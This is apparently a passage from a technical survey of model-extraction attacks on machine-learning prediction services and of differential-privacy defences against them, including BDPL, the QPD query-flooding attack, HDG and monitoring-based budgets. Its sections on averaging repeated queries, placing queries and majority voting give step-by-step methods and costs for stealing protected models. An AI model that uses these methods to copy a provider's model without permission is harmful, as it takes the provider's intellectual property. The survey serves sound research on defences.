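The journal version also measures utility on held-out test records, which resemble honest users' queries more closely than an attacker's queries do. Utility for the original layer again stayed above 80% except for logistic regression on Adult. The journal version also adds a survey dataset on happiness and a multi-class task on Adult. The extraction rate fell least, by 5–6%, for the multi-class neural networks.

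Zheng and colleagues argue that a small drop in the extraction rate late in an attack matters more than it seems. In one test without BDPL, an attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise the rate from 90% to 97%. BDPL cancelled this gain and spoiled 11% of the answers, or about 1,500. Each lost point does take the attacker more queries to make up than the one before, but at Amazon's price, the 15,000 queries cost $1.50.

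The team then tested BDPL on image classifiers against ActiveThief, an attack that queries the service with unrelated public photographs. When the attacker chose photographs at random, BDPL lowered the extraction rate by 1.5%. When the attacker chose varied images close to the boundary, BDPL lowered the rate by 4% on handwritten digits and 2.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The noise was more effective against the attack that probed the boundary, which fits the original argument. The effects are small, however, and the team suspect that the corner test becomes unreliable with thousands of input dimensions.

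They also concede that flipping labels can't stop attacks that use probabilities. A provider that uses BDPL has to withhold its confidence scores, or a customer can still extract the model by solving equations. The method can't protect a linear regression, which has no decision boundary.

### How later work rates it

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* reports that Yan's team "broke" BDPL with the QPD attack, which repeats queries and averages the answers. Demelius and colleagues say, more carefully, that the layer can't withstand the attack unless it caches its answers. Its designers specified caching, so a repeated query always gets the same answer and the attacker gains nothing by repeating it.

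The critics, Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues, also tested a much weaker setting. Both kept Δ at 1/8 but raised ε to 1, which flips 16% of labels in the zone instead of 46.5%. By the formula above, an attacker then needs about two noisy answers to match one exact label, compared with 200 at the original setting. Li's team report that the extraction rate for logistic regression on Mushrooms rose from 0.61 with 1,000 queries to 0.88 with 20,000, and was still rising when the test ended. Yan's team found that the protection was strong at first but "quickly wears off". These results show that a loose privacy budget fails against repeated queries, but they provide little evidence about BDPL at ε = 0.01 with stored answers.

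Both teams complain that Zheng's team gave no thought to setting the budget. That is unfair as stated, because the original experiments compared several budgets, all stricter than 1. But the experiments do not give a provider a rule for choosing one.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) objects that BDPL makes the provider return wrong labels on purpose, though with low probability. That probability is low on average, but an applicant near a lender's threshold gets a nearly random label, and asking again doesn't correct it because the layer stores the result.

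Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, challenge the central claim that noise near the boundary hurts attackers more than customers. They compare the share of correct answers that customers receive with the share of inputs on which the attacker's copy matches the target. For example, if 40% of queries fall in a region where the service flips labels with probability one half, customers get wrong answers to 20% of their queries. The attacker can't tell the target from a model that gives the opposite label throughout the region, and choosing between the two at random produces a copy that is wrong on 20% of inputs on average. The customers' share of correct answers and the copy's average match with the target are therefore both 80%.

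With 1,000 queries in the BDPL results, about 90% of the answers customers received were correct and the copy matched the original model on about 62% of inputs, a wide gap in the defence's favour. By 20,000 queries, both figures had moved towards 80%. The comparison may overstate BDPL's advantage, because the published extraction rates count only inputs in the zone near the decision boundary, while utility counts all queries.

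Their theorem doesn't quite fit this case, however. It requires the rival model to be of a type that the provider could have used, and no logistic regression can reverse its labels inside a band while keeping them outside it. It also requires a flipping probability of exactly one half, and BDPL's is lower. Xian and colleagues give it as 0.48, whereas the formula gives 0.465. For flipping probabilities that stay below one half everywhere, they prove that an attacker who picks the model that disagrees with the fewest noisy answers recovers every label of the target, given enough answers.

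## How averaging repeated answers removes fixed noise

If a service draws fresh noise for every answer, a customer can ask the same question many times and average the replies. When the noise has mean zero, positive and negative errors cancel, and the average approaches the true answer. Dwork warned the owners of statistical databases about this in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*.

In 2020, Li and colleagues used the same weakness to attack regression models. Their query-flooding parameter duplication (QPD) attack combines equation solving with a repeated-query database attack that some of them had published a year earlier. Yan and colleagues, an overlapping team, added a method for choosing the number of repeats. The journal version of their work is *Monitoring-Based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query Flooding-Based Model Extraction Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues,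 2022).

### The attack step by step

The attacker knows the type of model and its number of features, n, and can send queries from one account or from several. The service adds an independent draw from the same noise distribution to each answer. The attack then has four steps:

1. Choose n + 1 inputs that would give linearly independent equations if the answers were exact.
2. Send each input r times, which takes r(n + 1) queries.
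3. Average the r answers to each input.
4. Solve the n + 1 equations, with the averages in place of the exact answers.

Li's team solve the equations by Cramer's rule. Let X be the matrix of extended inputs and z the list of averages. They get the k-th coefficient by replacing the k-th column of X with z, taking the determinant, and dividing it by the determinant of X. Any other way of solving Xθ = z gives the same coefficients.

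Step 3 uses the law of large numbers to recover the true results with a stated probability of 1 − O(1/r). This probability only makes sense with a margin of error, because an average of noisy numbers almost never equals the true value exactly. By Chebyshev's inequality, for a margin t and noise with standard deviation σ, the average of r answers is off by t or more with probability at most σ²/(rt²).

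Averaging can recover the weights of a linear regression even when the noise has a nonzero mean. If a provider secretly adds 0.3 to every answer on top of the noise, all the averages come out 0.3 too high. The attacker's intercept is then wrong by 0.3, but the weights are unaffected because they depend only on differences between averages.

An attacker does not need averaging when the provider adds noise only once, during training. Li and colleagues point out that a regression trained on a noisy objective function is still linear. The service returns the noisy model's exact predictions, so n + 1 queries recover the coefficients behind the predictions it sells.

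### How fast the error falls

The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of r answers has variance rσ². Dividing the sum by r divides the variance by r², which leaves σ²/r. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true answer, is therefore

σ/√r

Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and each further correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

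An attacker can't beat this rate by processing the answers more cleverly, at least when the noise is Gaussian. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a neural network's scores. It proves that after M queries of one input, every method of estimating the true scores has a worst-case mean squared error of at least σ²/M per score, and that the plain average achieves this bound. In its experiments with repeated inputs, variance fell as expected.

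The theorem covers only recovering the answer to a single input and leaves open how many queries it takes to copy a whole model. For linear regression, classical statistics mostly resolves this question. With Gaussian noise, no unbiased estimate of a coefficient is more precise than least squares, and for n + 1 repeated inputs least squares gives the same coefficients as the QPD attack. Laplace noise is easier to remove because its sharp peak makes the median of many answers a better estimate than their average. An attacker who uses the median needs only about half as many repeats.

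To see what this costs, take a linear regression with two features, an intercept of 1 and weights of 1 and −1. Suppose that one training record can move a prediction by at most 0.1, and that the provider uses the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each answer. The formula for the noise gives

σ = √(2 ln(125,000)) · 0.1 ≈ 0.484

The attacker sends each of the queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) repeatedly and averages the answers to each. The first average estimates the intercept, and subtracting it from the other two estimates the two weights. Each weight is a difference between two independent averages, so its standard error is √2 times that of one average. The table uses Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query.

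| Repeats of each input | Error of each average | Error of each weight | Total queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.685 | 3 | under $0.01 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.069 | 300 | $0.03 |
| 2,348 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 7,044 | $0.70 |
| 234,722 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 704,166 | $70 |

With 2,348 repeats of each query, the averages might be 1.008, 1.995 and −0.011. The attacker then gets an intercept of 1.008 and weights of 0.987 and −1.019. At a tenth of a second per query, the speed that Tramèr's team measured on Amazon, the attack takes about 12 minutes.

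A larger sensitivity makes averaging more expensive. With the sensitivity of √3 that Li's team derive, the same precision takes 300 times as many queries, or about 2.1 million, which would cost $211. But that much noise would also obscure the answers to an honest customer, who asks each question only once.

This is consistent with the theorems of differential privacy. Under simple composition, 7,044 answers with a privacy budget of 1 each use a total budget of 7,044, and a guarantee that weak rules out practically nothing. The provider mistakenly fixes the budget for each answer without limiting the total.

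### Where to place the queries

Linearly independent inputs are enough when the answers are exact, but when the answers are noisy, the distance between the inputs also matters. Suppose the attacker replaces (1, 0) with (0.1, 0). The three equations are still independent, but the attacker now estimates the first weight by dividing the difference between two averages by 0.1. The error after 2,348 repeats is therefore 0.14, ten times as large as before, and reducing it to its earlier size takes a hundred times as many repeats. In Cramer's rule, the same problem appears as division by a small determinant, which here falls from 1 to 0.1.

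Good placement has the opposite effect. Take a model with three features that each run from −1 to 1, and suppose that the attacker sends

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

To get the first weight, the attacker adds the averages for the two inputs that begin with 1, subtracts the averages for the other two, and divides by four. Every coefficient uses all four averages, so its error is half that of a single average. With σ = 0.484, the attacker must repeat each input 587 times, for a total of 2,348 queries, to reduce the error in every coefficient to 0.01. If the attacker instead sends an input of zeros and then raises one feature at a time to 1, reaching the same precision in the weights takes 18,780 queries.

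Plans of this kind exist for many larger numbers of features. With such a plan, the error of each coefficient is σ divided by the square root of the total number of queries, regardless of how many features the model has. Extra features still give the provider some protection, because the errors of all the coefficients add up in a prediction. Columns that encode categories also restrict the attacker, unless the service accepts contradictory inputs, such as a mushroom cap that is both red and green.

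An attacker who wants to look like an ordinary customer must give up some of this efficiency. Li's team used queries correlated with the training data in their experiments. In real records, features often vary together, as income and debt may among loan applicants, so inputs like these lie close to a line or plane. The attacker then needs more repeats to estimate each weight separately.

The calculation doesn't depend on exact repeats either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that active learning methods for regression can tolerate noise without repeating queries, by drawing inputs from a well-chosen distribution. They also cite a result that a regression's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries, and that choosing inputs actively can improve only the constant factor, not this rate.

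### Choosing the number of repeats

An attacker usually doesn't know σ, so they can't calculate r in advance. Yan's team solves this with a loop. The attacker sends every input twice, tests whether the noise looks Gaussian or Laplace, and computes a 95% confidence interval for each true answer, a range built to contain the true value 95% of the time. If any interval is longer than a chosen threshold, the attacker doubles r and tries again.

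For Gaussian noise, the interval extends 1.96 · s/√r to either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the answers so far. (The paper calls s the variance, presumably by mistake.) In the example above, an attacker who wants intervals no longer than 0.04 needs about 2,255 repeats. The intervals are typically still slightly too long at 2,048, so the loop would usually stop at 4,096. Doubling therefore wastes up to half the queries, but it finds a sufficient number in about a dozen rounds, and the attacker doesn't need to know the privacy budget.

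The formula for Laplace noise can't work as published. It multiplies the average distance of the answers from their median by a fixed quantile of the Laplace distribution, and this product doesn't shrink toward zero as the number of repeated answers, r, grows. It describes the likely range of a single answer rather than of the average, so the loop would never end if the threshold were small. This does little harm to the attack, because averages of many Laplace draws are close to Gaussian, and the attacker can use the Gaussian interval for both kinds of noise. The attacker then doesn't need to test the noise's distribution, which would be hard to do because two answers per input reveal very little about its shape.

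### Averaging probabilities before taking log-odds

If the provider adds noise to a logistic regression's log-odds, the attack works the same way as it does for linear regression. If the noise is on the probability, the attacker has to average the noisy probabilities first and then convert the average to log-odds, because converting each one before averaging does not converge to the right answer.

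The log-odds curve gets steeper as the probability approaches 1, so an upward error changes the log-odds by more than an equal downward error does. Take a true probability of p = 0.881, which has log-odds of 2, and noise with σ = 0.03. A score of 0.911 converts to 2.33 and a score of 0.851 to 1.74, and these average 2.03. Over many answers, the average of the converted scores settles near 2.035, and further repeats can't remove the bias. For small noise, it is approximately

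½σ² · (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²)

which is positive above one half, negative below it and zero at one half. About one answer in 28,000 will also exceed 1 and have no log-odds at all.

Averaging the answers before computing the log-odds replaces σ² in this formula with σ²/r. After 1,000 repeats, the bias in the log-odds is about 0.00003, while the random error is about 0.009. The random error is the probability's error divided by p(1 − p), so it depends on the input. This multiplies the probability's error by 4 at p = 0.5, by 9.5 at 0.881 and by 101 at 0.99. The required number of repeats grows with the square of this factor, so an attacker needs over 600 times as many at 0.99 as at 0.5.

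Averaging answers before converting them to log-odds is not enough if the service clips its answers, returning 1 for anything above 1 and 0 for anything below 0. With σ = 0.484 and a true probability of 0.881, the clipped answers average about 0.748, which gives log-odds of 1.09 instead of 2. Clipping removes more upward error than downward error here, which pulls the average towards 0.5.

The attacker can correct this too by estimating the noise level from the clipped answers. In the example, 40.3% of the answers are exactly 1 and 3.5% are exactly 0. On the bell curve, these shares put the true probability 0.246 standard deviations below 1 and 1.818 above 0. The range from 0 to 1 is thus 2.064 standard deviations wide, so σ = 0.484 and p = 1.818 × 0.484 ≈ 0.88. Alternatively, the attacker can look for inputs with scores near 0.5, where clipping affects both sides equally and causes no bias.

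### Voting on noisy labels

When the service returns labels, the attacker takes a majority vote instead of an average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this defeats any flipping rate that stays below one half. Let q be the number of queries that an active learning attack needs when every label is true, and let δ be its probability of failure. If the service flips no label with a probability above ρ, and ρ is below one half, then an attacker can reach the same precision, with a failure probability of at most 2δ, using

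8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries.

In the proof, the attacker runs the original attack but sends each query r times and keeps the more frequent label. If all q of these majority labels are correct, the attack proceeds as if the service had never flipped a label. The Chernoff bound, a standard bound on sums of random events, limits the chance that a given majority label is wrong to e^(−r(½ − ρ)²/2). The attacker chooses r so that this bound equals δ/q. The chance that any of the q labels is wrong is then at most δ, and the original attack's failure probability adds another δ, for a total of at most 2δ.

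The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² has the same origin as the σ/√r law. Among r answers, true labels outnumber false ones by r(1 − 2ρ) on average, while chance shifts this margin by at most about √r in either direction. For the margin to reliably exceed the random variation, r must be several times 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The logarithm appears because a longer attack involves more votes, and every vote must be right.

The condition on ρ must hold for every input, because voting can fail where labels are no better than a coin toss. This explains why active learning failed against the defence of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, where the flipping probability averaged about one half at the queried points. With more than two classes, voting can succeed even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class service returns the true label 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong label appears less than 7% of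 the time, so the true label easily gets the most votes.

The formula gives more repeats than necessary. With q = 900, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.4, it gives 2,282 repeats of each query, for a total of about two million queries costing $205. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound, which replaces the 8 with a 2 and lowers the cost to $51. Chandrasekaran and colleagues themselves call voting "an expensive proposition" and used a different method in their experiments.

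That method, dimension coupling, comes from Chen, Hassani and Karbasi. It breaks the search for a boundary in d dimensions into d − 1 smaller problems, solves each one while accounting for a known flipping rate, and combines the results. Extracting the linear classifier with 64 features to a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 with 40% of the labels flipped. The noisy extraction cost $3.65, about 40 times as much. In their experiments, extraction with noise took between one and 20 minutes. The algorithm requires the flipping rate as an input, but an attacker can estimate it by repeating one query.

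No attack can improve much on this figure. A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.029 bits of information. Determining the direction of the weights to this precision takes roughly 840 bits, so any attack needs about 29,000 such labels.

BDPL's main setting flips 46.5% of labels near the boundary. If every repeat drew a fresh flip, the majority of 800 repeats would be right about 98% of the time. True labels would outnumber flipped ones by 56 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28, so the majority would be wrong only if the lead fell about two standard deviations below its average. In the earlier line search, repeating each of the 17 queries near the boundary 800 times would raise the chance of getting all of them right from 1 in 41,000 to about two in three, and would cost $1.36. Repeating each one 2,200 times would raise that chance to about 99% and cost $3.74.

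If the service applied this flip rate to every label, an attacker would need at least about 240,000 queries, or $24, for the classifier with 64 features, according to the information argument. All these figures assume a fresh flip for each query, but BDPL as designed stores its answers.

### The experiments on protected models

Li and colleagues ran the QPD attack on logistic regressions behind BDPL at the looser setting of ε = 1, which flips 16% of labels near the boundary. They report these extraction rates:

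| Queries | Mushroom | Iris | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 15,000 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The paper reports that similarity to the target increases with the number of repeats on all datasets. All three rates do end higher than they start, but two of them dip at 15,000 queries. The dip on Iris may not be meaningful, because the test set has only 30 records (30% of 100), so each record accounts for about three percentage points.

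The low rates at the start are harder to explain. At a flipping rate of 16%, a majority vote over seven repeats is right 98% of the time. The Iris model has four features and five coefficients, so 1,000 queries allow at least 200 repeats of each input, and almost every vote should be right. Yet the copy agreed with its target on only 62% of inputs. If BDPL drew a new flip for each query, something other than noise must have limited the attack. If it stored its answers, repeats can't explain the later improvement.

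A likely cause is that the attack, as Li's team describe it, puts the averages directly into linear equations. This is correct for numerical answers, but an averaged label shows only which side of the boundary an input lies on, not how far away it is. An attacker with labels should use the votes to find points on the boundary and set w·x + β to zero there, as Lowd and Meek did. Li's team say they constructed their queries with the methods of Lowd and Meek and of Tramèr's team, so they may have done something similar, but the steps they list don't include it. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that this loose setting of BDPL can be broken, and probably understates how easily.

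Li and colleagues also attacked linear regression models, which they left unprotected because they knew of no defence based on differential privacy against extraction from them. Exact answers to n + 1 independent queries should leave no error beyond rounding, but the mean squared difference between copy and target was 0.60 on the Forestfires dataset after 1,000 queries and 0.54 after 20,000. On UJIIndoor it fell from 0.48 to 0.46, and on GeoOriginal it stayed near 0.014. Averaging can't account for these declines, because repeating an exact answer adds no information. They do not explain the remaining error, and the figures provide no evidence about how well noise protects a model.

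Yan and colleagues attacked logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets, using their loop to choose the number of repeats. They tested two defenses separately, BDPL at the same loose setting and rounding scores to two decimals. The copies agreed with their targets on more than 80% of test inputs in every case, close to the result without protection. BDPL protected slightly better than rounding.

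Averaging can't explain the rounding result either, since a rounded score is the same every time. Another of their experiments has a similar inconsistency. They state that n + 1 queries should ideally extract a linear model completely. But when they attacked a spam filter with 46 features, behind a service that monitored queries but added no noise, the copy reached 69.9% agreement after 17 rounds of queries and 89.9% after 36, whereas plain equation solving would have finished in one round. The σ/√r law and the noisy-label experiments of Chandrasekaran's team therefore support the case against fixed noise better than the QPD results do.

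Both teams expect the attack to work on neural networks too, with the averaged answers used to train a copy. *CREDIT* (2026), which presents a method for proving that someone has copied a neural network, tests its own Gaussian noise against an attacker who averages repeated answers and has a fixed total number of queries. More repeats left fewer queries for distinct inputs, and the copy got worse. Noise that grows with use is another obstacle. Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) report in *ADAGE* that such a defence for graph neural networks withstood three kinds of adaptive attacker. An attacker copying a regression model doesn't have to trade distinct inputs for repeats, because n + 1 distinct inputs are enough and every further query can go towards reducing the noise.

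## The case for adapting the privacy budget

Li et al. and Yan et al. attribute the success of averaging to the constant privacy budget, but both still favor adding noise. They argue that a service that set a separate budget for each answer could still serve ordinary customers well while denying an attacker the unlimited, equally accurate answers that averaging requires.

The High-Dimensional Gaussian (HDG) mechanism, from Li's team, calculates budgets for each group of queries so that the noise meets limits the provider has set in advance. Monitoring-based differential privacy, from Yan's team, estimates how much of the model has leaked so far and cuts the budget as the estimate rises.

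### The High-Dimensional Gaussian mechanism

An equation-solving attack on a model with n features needs n + 1 independent answers, so HDG treats n + 1 queries as the unit to protect. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the incoming queries into random groups of n + 1.
2. Take a distortion target for each feature, which states how much protection that feature should get.
3. Find privacy budgets for the group that satisfy two constraints. The utility constraint caps the error in the answers, and the security constraint requires enough noise to meet the distortion targets.
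4. Add Gaussian noise to each query before the model processes it, and add more to the answer.

Separate targets let a lender guard the weight on income, say, more closely than the weight on age.

Many sets of budgets may satisfy both constraints. HDG uses a genetic algorithm to search for the most even set, the one whose budgets vary least. The algorithm keeps a pool of candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats. Even budgets keep the total noise down because the variance of Gaussian noise is proportional to 1/ε². If two answers split a budget of 2 equally, their relative noise variances are 1 and 1, a total of 2. If they split it into 1.5 and 0.5, the variances are about 0.44 and 4, a total of about 4.44.

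A linear regression passes noise on the query straight through to the answer. Write η for the noise on the input and ν for the noise on the output. The customer receives

f(x + η) + ν = a·x + b + a·η + ν

With weights of 1 and −1 and input noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, the term a·η has a standard deviation of 0.14. Output noise of standard deviation 0.1 brings the total to 0.17. The customer knows x but not η, so both sides of the equation they write down contain errors.

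Li's team tested HDG against their own QPD attack. For logistic regression, the extraction rate stayed near 50%, while the service's answers were about 86% accurate. Random guessing would match a yes-or-no model half the time, so by this measure the attacker learned nothing. The same attack had reached an extraction rate of 88% against BDPL with a loose budget.

For linear regression, the defence raised the mean squared difference between the copy's predictions and the target's from at most 0.60 to above 15. The answers to customers had a mean squared error of no more than 0.45. The defence aims for this gap between the attacker's error and the customer's. An honest customer uses each answer directly, but an attacker has to solve a system of equations, which magnifies the noise when the inputs are nearly redundant.

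A larger budget weakened the protection only a little. With ε between 5 and 20, the extraction rate rose to 0.63 at most, and the error of the linear copies fell to about 14. These budgets are very loose by the usual standards of differential privacy. At ε = 20, changing one training record can make an output up to 485 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee can hardly explain why the attack was limited in this test.

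The figures look less impressive beside some simple alternatives. An attacker who trained a copy directly on labels that are 86% accurate should do far better than chance, so an extraction rate of 50% may reflect how badly equation solving works on noisy answers more than how much those answers reveal. The linear results raise a similar doubt. If the outcomes in these tests ran from 0 to 1, as they do in the team's sensitivity calculation, always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. That is far lower than the extracted copy's error, but it is also lower than the error in the worst of the answers customers were paying for.

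### Does the sensitivity of √3 hold?

Li's team scale their noise to a sensitivity of √3 for data that run from 0 to 1, but in their appendix they calculate this figure from only one extreme pair of neighbouring datasets. This pair shows that the sensitivity is at least √3. A privacy guarantee needs an upper limit over all pairs, and they don't rule out a larger difference for another pair.

Other pairs do worse, at least for ordinary least squares. Take a model with two features and a training set of any size in which

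- many records have the features (0, 0) and the outcome 0,
- many records have the features (1, 1) and the outcome 1,
- a single record has the features (0.5, 0.6) and the outcome 1.

Every feature and outcome lies between 0 and 1, and a plane with intercept 0 and weights −4 and 5 fits all the records exactly. If one record's outcome changes from 1 to 0, the new plane also fits exactly, but its weights are 6 and −5. The prediction for the query (0, 1) then drops from 5 to −5, a change of 10, which is nearly six times √3.

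The two features are almost identical in the training data, so a single unusual record determines how the model separates them. Moving that record to (0.5, 0.51) raises the difference to 100, and moving it even closer raises the difference further, so the sensitivity has no upper limit. Logistic regression also has this weakness when a line separates the two classes perfectly, because training without a penalty pushes the weights, and therefore the log-odds, towards infinity.

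A provider could fix this by penalizing large weights or by clipping every linear prediction to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty would limit the effect of any one record, but that limit would depend on the penalty's strength. Clipping would reduce the sensitivity of one answer to 1, which is less than √3. Without either step, noise scaled to √3 doesn't meet the intended privacy budget.

Li withdrew the paper in April 2020, less than ten weeks after posting it. The notice mentions many mistakes and "a serious mistake" in the content but doesn't identify the serious one. It could be the sensitivity, or a worked example that runs in the opposite direction to the formula it is meant to illustrate. All the experimental figures for HDG come from the withdrawn version, so they deserve little weight.

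### The successor to HDG

Largely the same group returned to the problem three years later. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Regression Models With Personalized Local Differential Privacy*, keep the high-dimensional Gaussian noise but add it to the model's coefficients, adapting it as the service runs. Local differential privacy is a variant in which the holder of a piece of data randomises it before releasing anything. The definition in *AlignDP* (2025), a paper on protecting the outputs of language models, is that a mechanism M satisfies it with budget ε if, for all inputs x and x′ and every output y,

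Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

This definition, unlike the ordinary one, compares any two inputs, however different. When the coefficients are the input, the guarantee applies to what the provider wants to hide.

When a service adds noise to a model's coefficients instead of its answers, the amount of noise in each answer depends on the query. Suppose the service adds fresh noise to the intercept and to each of two weights before every prediction. The answer to the query (0, 0) then contains only the intercept's noise, because both weights are multiplied by zero, while the answer to (1, 1) contains the sum of all three noise terms. If those terms are independent and have equal variance, the second answer has three times the variance of the first.

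Li's team write that "complete mitigation is difficult", and their scheme aims only to make the attack less effective while keeping the model useful. In their experiments, an attacker needed four times as many queries to get the same result as against an existing defence based on differential privacy. By the σ/√r law, a provider could force the same increase by doubling the standard deviation of fixed noise, so the new scheme's advantage must be that customers lose less accuracy. The extra queries would add little to the attacker's bill. At Amazon's old price, an attack that took 20,000 queries and cost $2 would now take 80,000 and cost $8.

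### Monitoring-based differential privacy

Most monitoring defences end in a yes-or-no decision. In the general form that Zhao and colleagues give, a monitor calculates a score from a customer's queries and the model's answers, and it flags the customer when the score exceeds a threshold. The survey describes the difficulty with this: a sensitive detector flags legitimate customers and disrupts their service, while a lax one misses attacks. Yan's team avoid the single threshold by turning the score into a gradual penalty. A customer who looks slightly suspicious gets slightly noisier answers, and a false alarm costs some accuracy instead of an account. (Zhao's team describe the method the other way round, as noise in the detection process that reduces false positives.)

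The method sets the privacy budget for an existing defence based on differential privacy, such as BDPL, and changes that budget after each query. It has no noise mechanism of its own.

The monitor computes its leakage score from correlation and entropy. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a label that is "yes" nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Both measures matter for extraction because strongly correlated inputs give nearly redundant equations, and a customer learns little from an answer they could have predicted.

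Yan's team compared their monitor with an existing one during their attack on the spam filter, which was trained on the Email Spam dataset. After 17 rounds of queries, the true extraction rate was 69.9%. Their monitor estimated 60.7%, and the existing one estimated 29.5%.

The new monitor's estimate is clearly more useful than its rival's, but the comparison overstates the advantage. The rival's figure of 29.5% can hardly be an estimate of agreement, since a random copy would agree with the filter about half the time. The rival probably measures something else, and a provider who knew its scale could set the alarm accordingly. The new monitor also underestimates the leak, which is unsafe because a provider relying on it would add too little noise.

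### How the budget shrinks

The provider chooses a total budget ε and a leakage limit L_t. When the i-th query arrives, the monitor reports the current leakage L_i, and the answer gets the budget

ε_i = √(p(L_t − L_i)), with p = 9ε²/(4L_t³)

The budget falls slowly while little has leaked and steeply near the limit, where it reaches zero. The value of p makes the area under this curve equal to the total budget. The area from L = 0 to L = L_t is ⅔ · √p · L_t^(3/2), and setting it equal to ε gives the formula for p.

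For L_t = 10 and ε = 20/3, p is exactly 0.1. The table shows the budget for the first answer at different levels of leakage, and its noise relative to that of an answer with no recorded leakage. The noise values are for a mechanism whose noise is proportional to 1/ε, such as the Laplace mechanism.

| Leakage L_i | Budget for the answer | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
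| 7.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0 | no finite amount |

Underestimating leakage matters most near the limit. Suppose the monitor underestimates it by about 13%, as on Email Spam. At a true leakage of 9, the monitor reports 7.8, and the service answers with a budget of 0.47 instead of 0.32. At a true leakage of 10, the service should reveal nothing more, but it still answers with a budget of 0.36.

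The table covers only one answer. If p stayed at 0.1 and the monitor recorded no leakage, every answer would cost 1, and the total of 6.67 would run out on the seventh query. The service therefore subtracts each answer's budget from the total and recalculates p from what is left. Dividing ε_i by the remaining budget gives the share that one answer spends:

(3/(2L_t)) · √(1 − L_i/L_t)

With L_t = 10 and no leakage, this is 15%. Each query leaves 85% of the previous amount, so about 4% remains after 20 queries, even if the monitor has recorded no leakage.

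| Query | Budget for the answer | Relative noise | Total budget left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 4.3 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.046 | 22 | 3.9% |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 565 | 0.15% |

This rule is the best argument for adapting the budget because it limits the total privacy loss, which fixed noise can't do. However many queries the customer sends, the budgets of all the answers add up to less than 20/3, and under composition the total privacy loss is at most that sum.

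The shrinking budget also spoils simple averaging. If a customer repeats one query while the monitor records nothing, the average of 20 answers under a fixed budget has less than a quarter of the first answer's error. Under the shrinking budget, the average is most accurate after five answers, when its error is 0.65 times that of the first. Each later answer makes the average noisier, and by the twentieth it is twice as noisy as the first answer alone. A customer who gave the early answers more weight would lose less accuracy.

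High leakage reduces the share of the budget that each answer spends, which leaves more for later answers. A customer whose leakage stays at 5 is more suspicious than one whose leakage stays at 0, and gets a worse first answer (a budget of 0.71 against 1.00) but a better twenty-first (0.075 against 0.039). Over a long series of queries, the number of answers matters more than what the monitor finds.

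When a service returns labels by randomised response, an answer with a budget of 0.039 is the true label 51% of the time, down from 73% for the first answer. Any customer assessing more than a couple of dozen applicants would reach this point. A provider can delay it by raising L_t. At L_t = 1,000, an unsuspicious query uses 0.15% of the remaining budget, so 462 queries use half of it. But to keep the first answer's budget at 1, the provider has to raise the total budget to 667, which guarantees practically no privacy.

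### What monitoring achieved

Yan's team held the extraction rate at 50–60% with monitoring-based differential privacy, compared with more than 80% under BDPL with a fixed budget. The difference matters to a provider because a copy of a yes-or-no model that agrees with its target 55% of the time is hardly better than random guessing.

The results are stronger evidence than those for HDG, because Yan's team did not withdraw their paper and a journal published a revised version in 2022. The allocation rule also gives a reason to expect the attack to stall, since the later answers are almost entirely noise. The experiments don't show how much of the protection came from the monitor. A service that ignored the leakage score and used 15% of its remaining budget on each answer would also have stopped plain averaging.

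Yan's team don't claim to have solved the problem. By their own account, the method slows the attack and doesn't end it.

### Adaptive defences since then

ADAGE, which Xu and colleagues designed for graph neural networks, is the later defence most similar to monitoring-based differential privacy. Graph neural networks make predictions about the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social platform. An attacker needs varied queries to steal all of such a model, because they have to see how it behaves across the whole input space. The team tested this by copying a model with queries on random nodes and then with queries on nodes similar to each other. The random queries produced the better copy whether the service returned probabilities, the model's internal representation of a node, or a two-dimensional projection of that representation.

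ADAGE therefore measures how varied a customer's queries are. Before the service opens, the provider divides the training graph into communities, which are groups of nodes more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the graph. For each query, the service finds the nearest community in the model's internal representation and adds it to the list of communities the customer's account has covered. The service distorts its answers more as the account covers a larger share of all communities. A customer who advertises to one group of similar users, or looks for fraud in one part of a transaction network, covers few communities and keeps getting accurate answers.

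Unlike the rule of Yan's team, ADAGE does not penalise honest customers for a long series of similar queries. The same feature would make it a poor defence for a regression model. An attacker who repeats n + 1 inputs thousands of times covers at most n + 1 groups of inputs, however the provider defines the groups, so the penalty stops rising after the first round. Varied queries are a good sign of extraction when a model is complicated enough to require them. ADAGE also tracks customers by account, while the QPD attack allows for several accounts.

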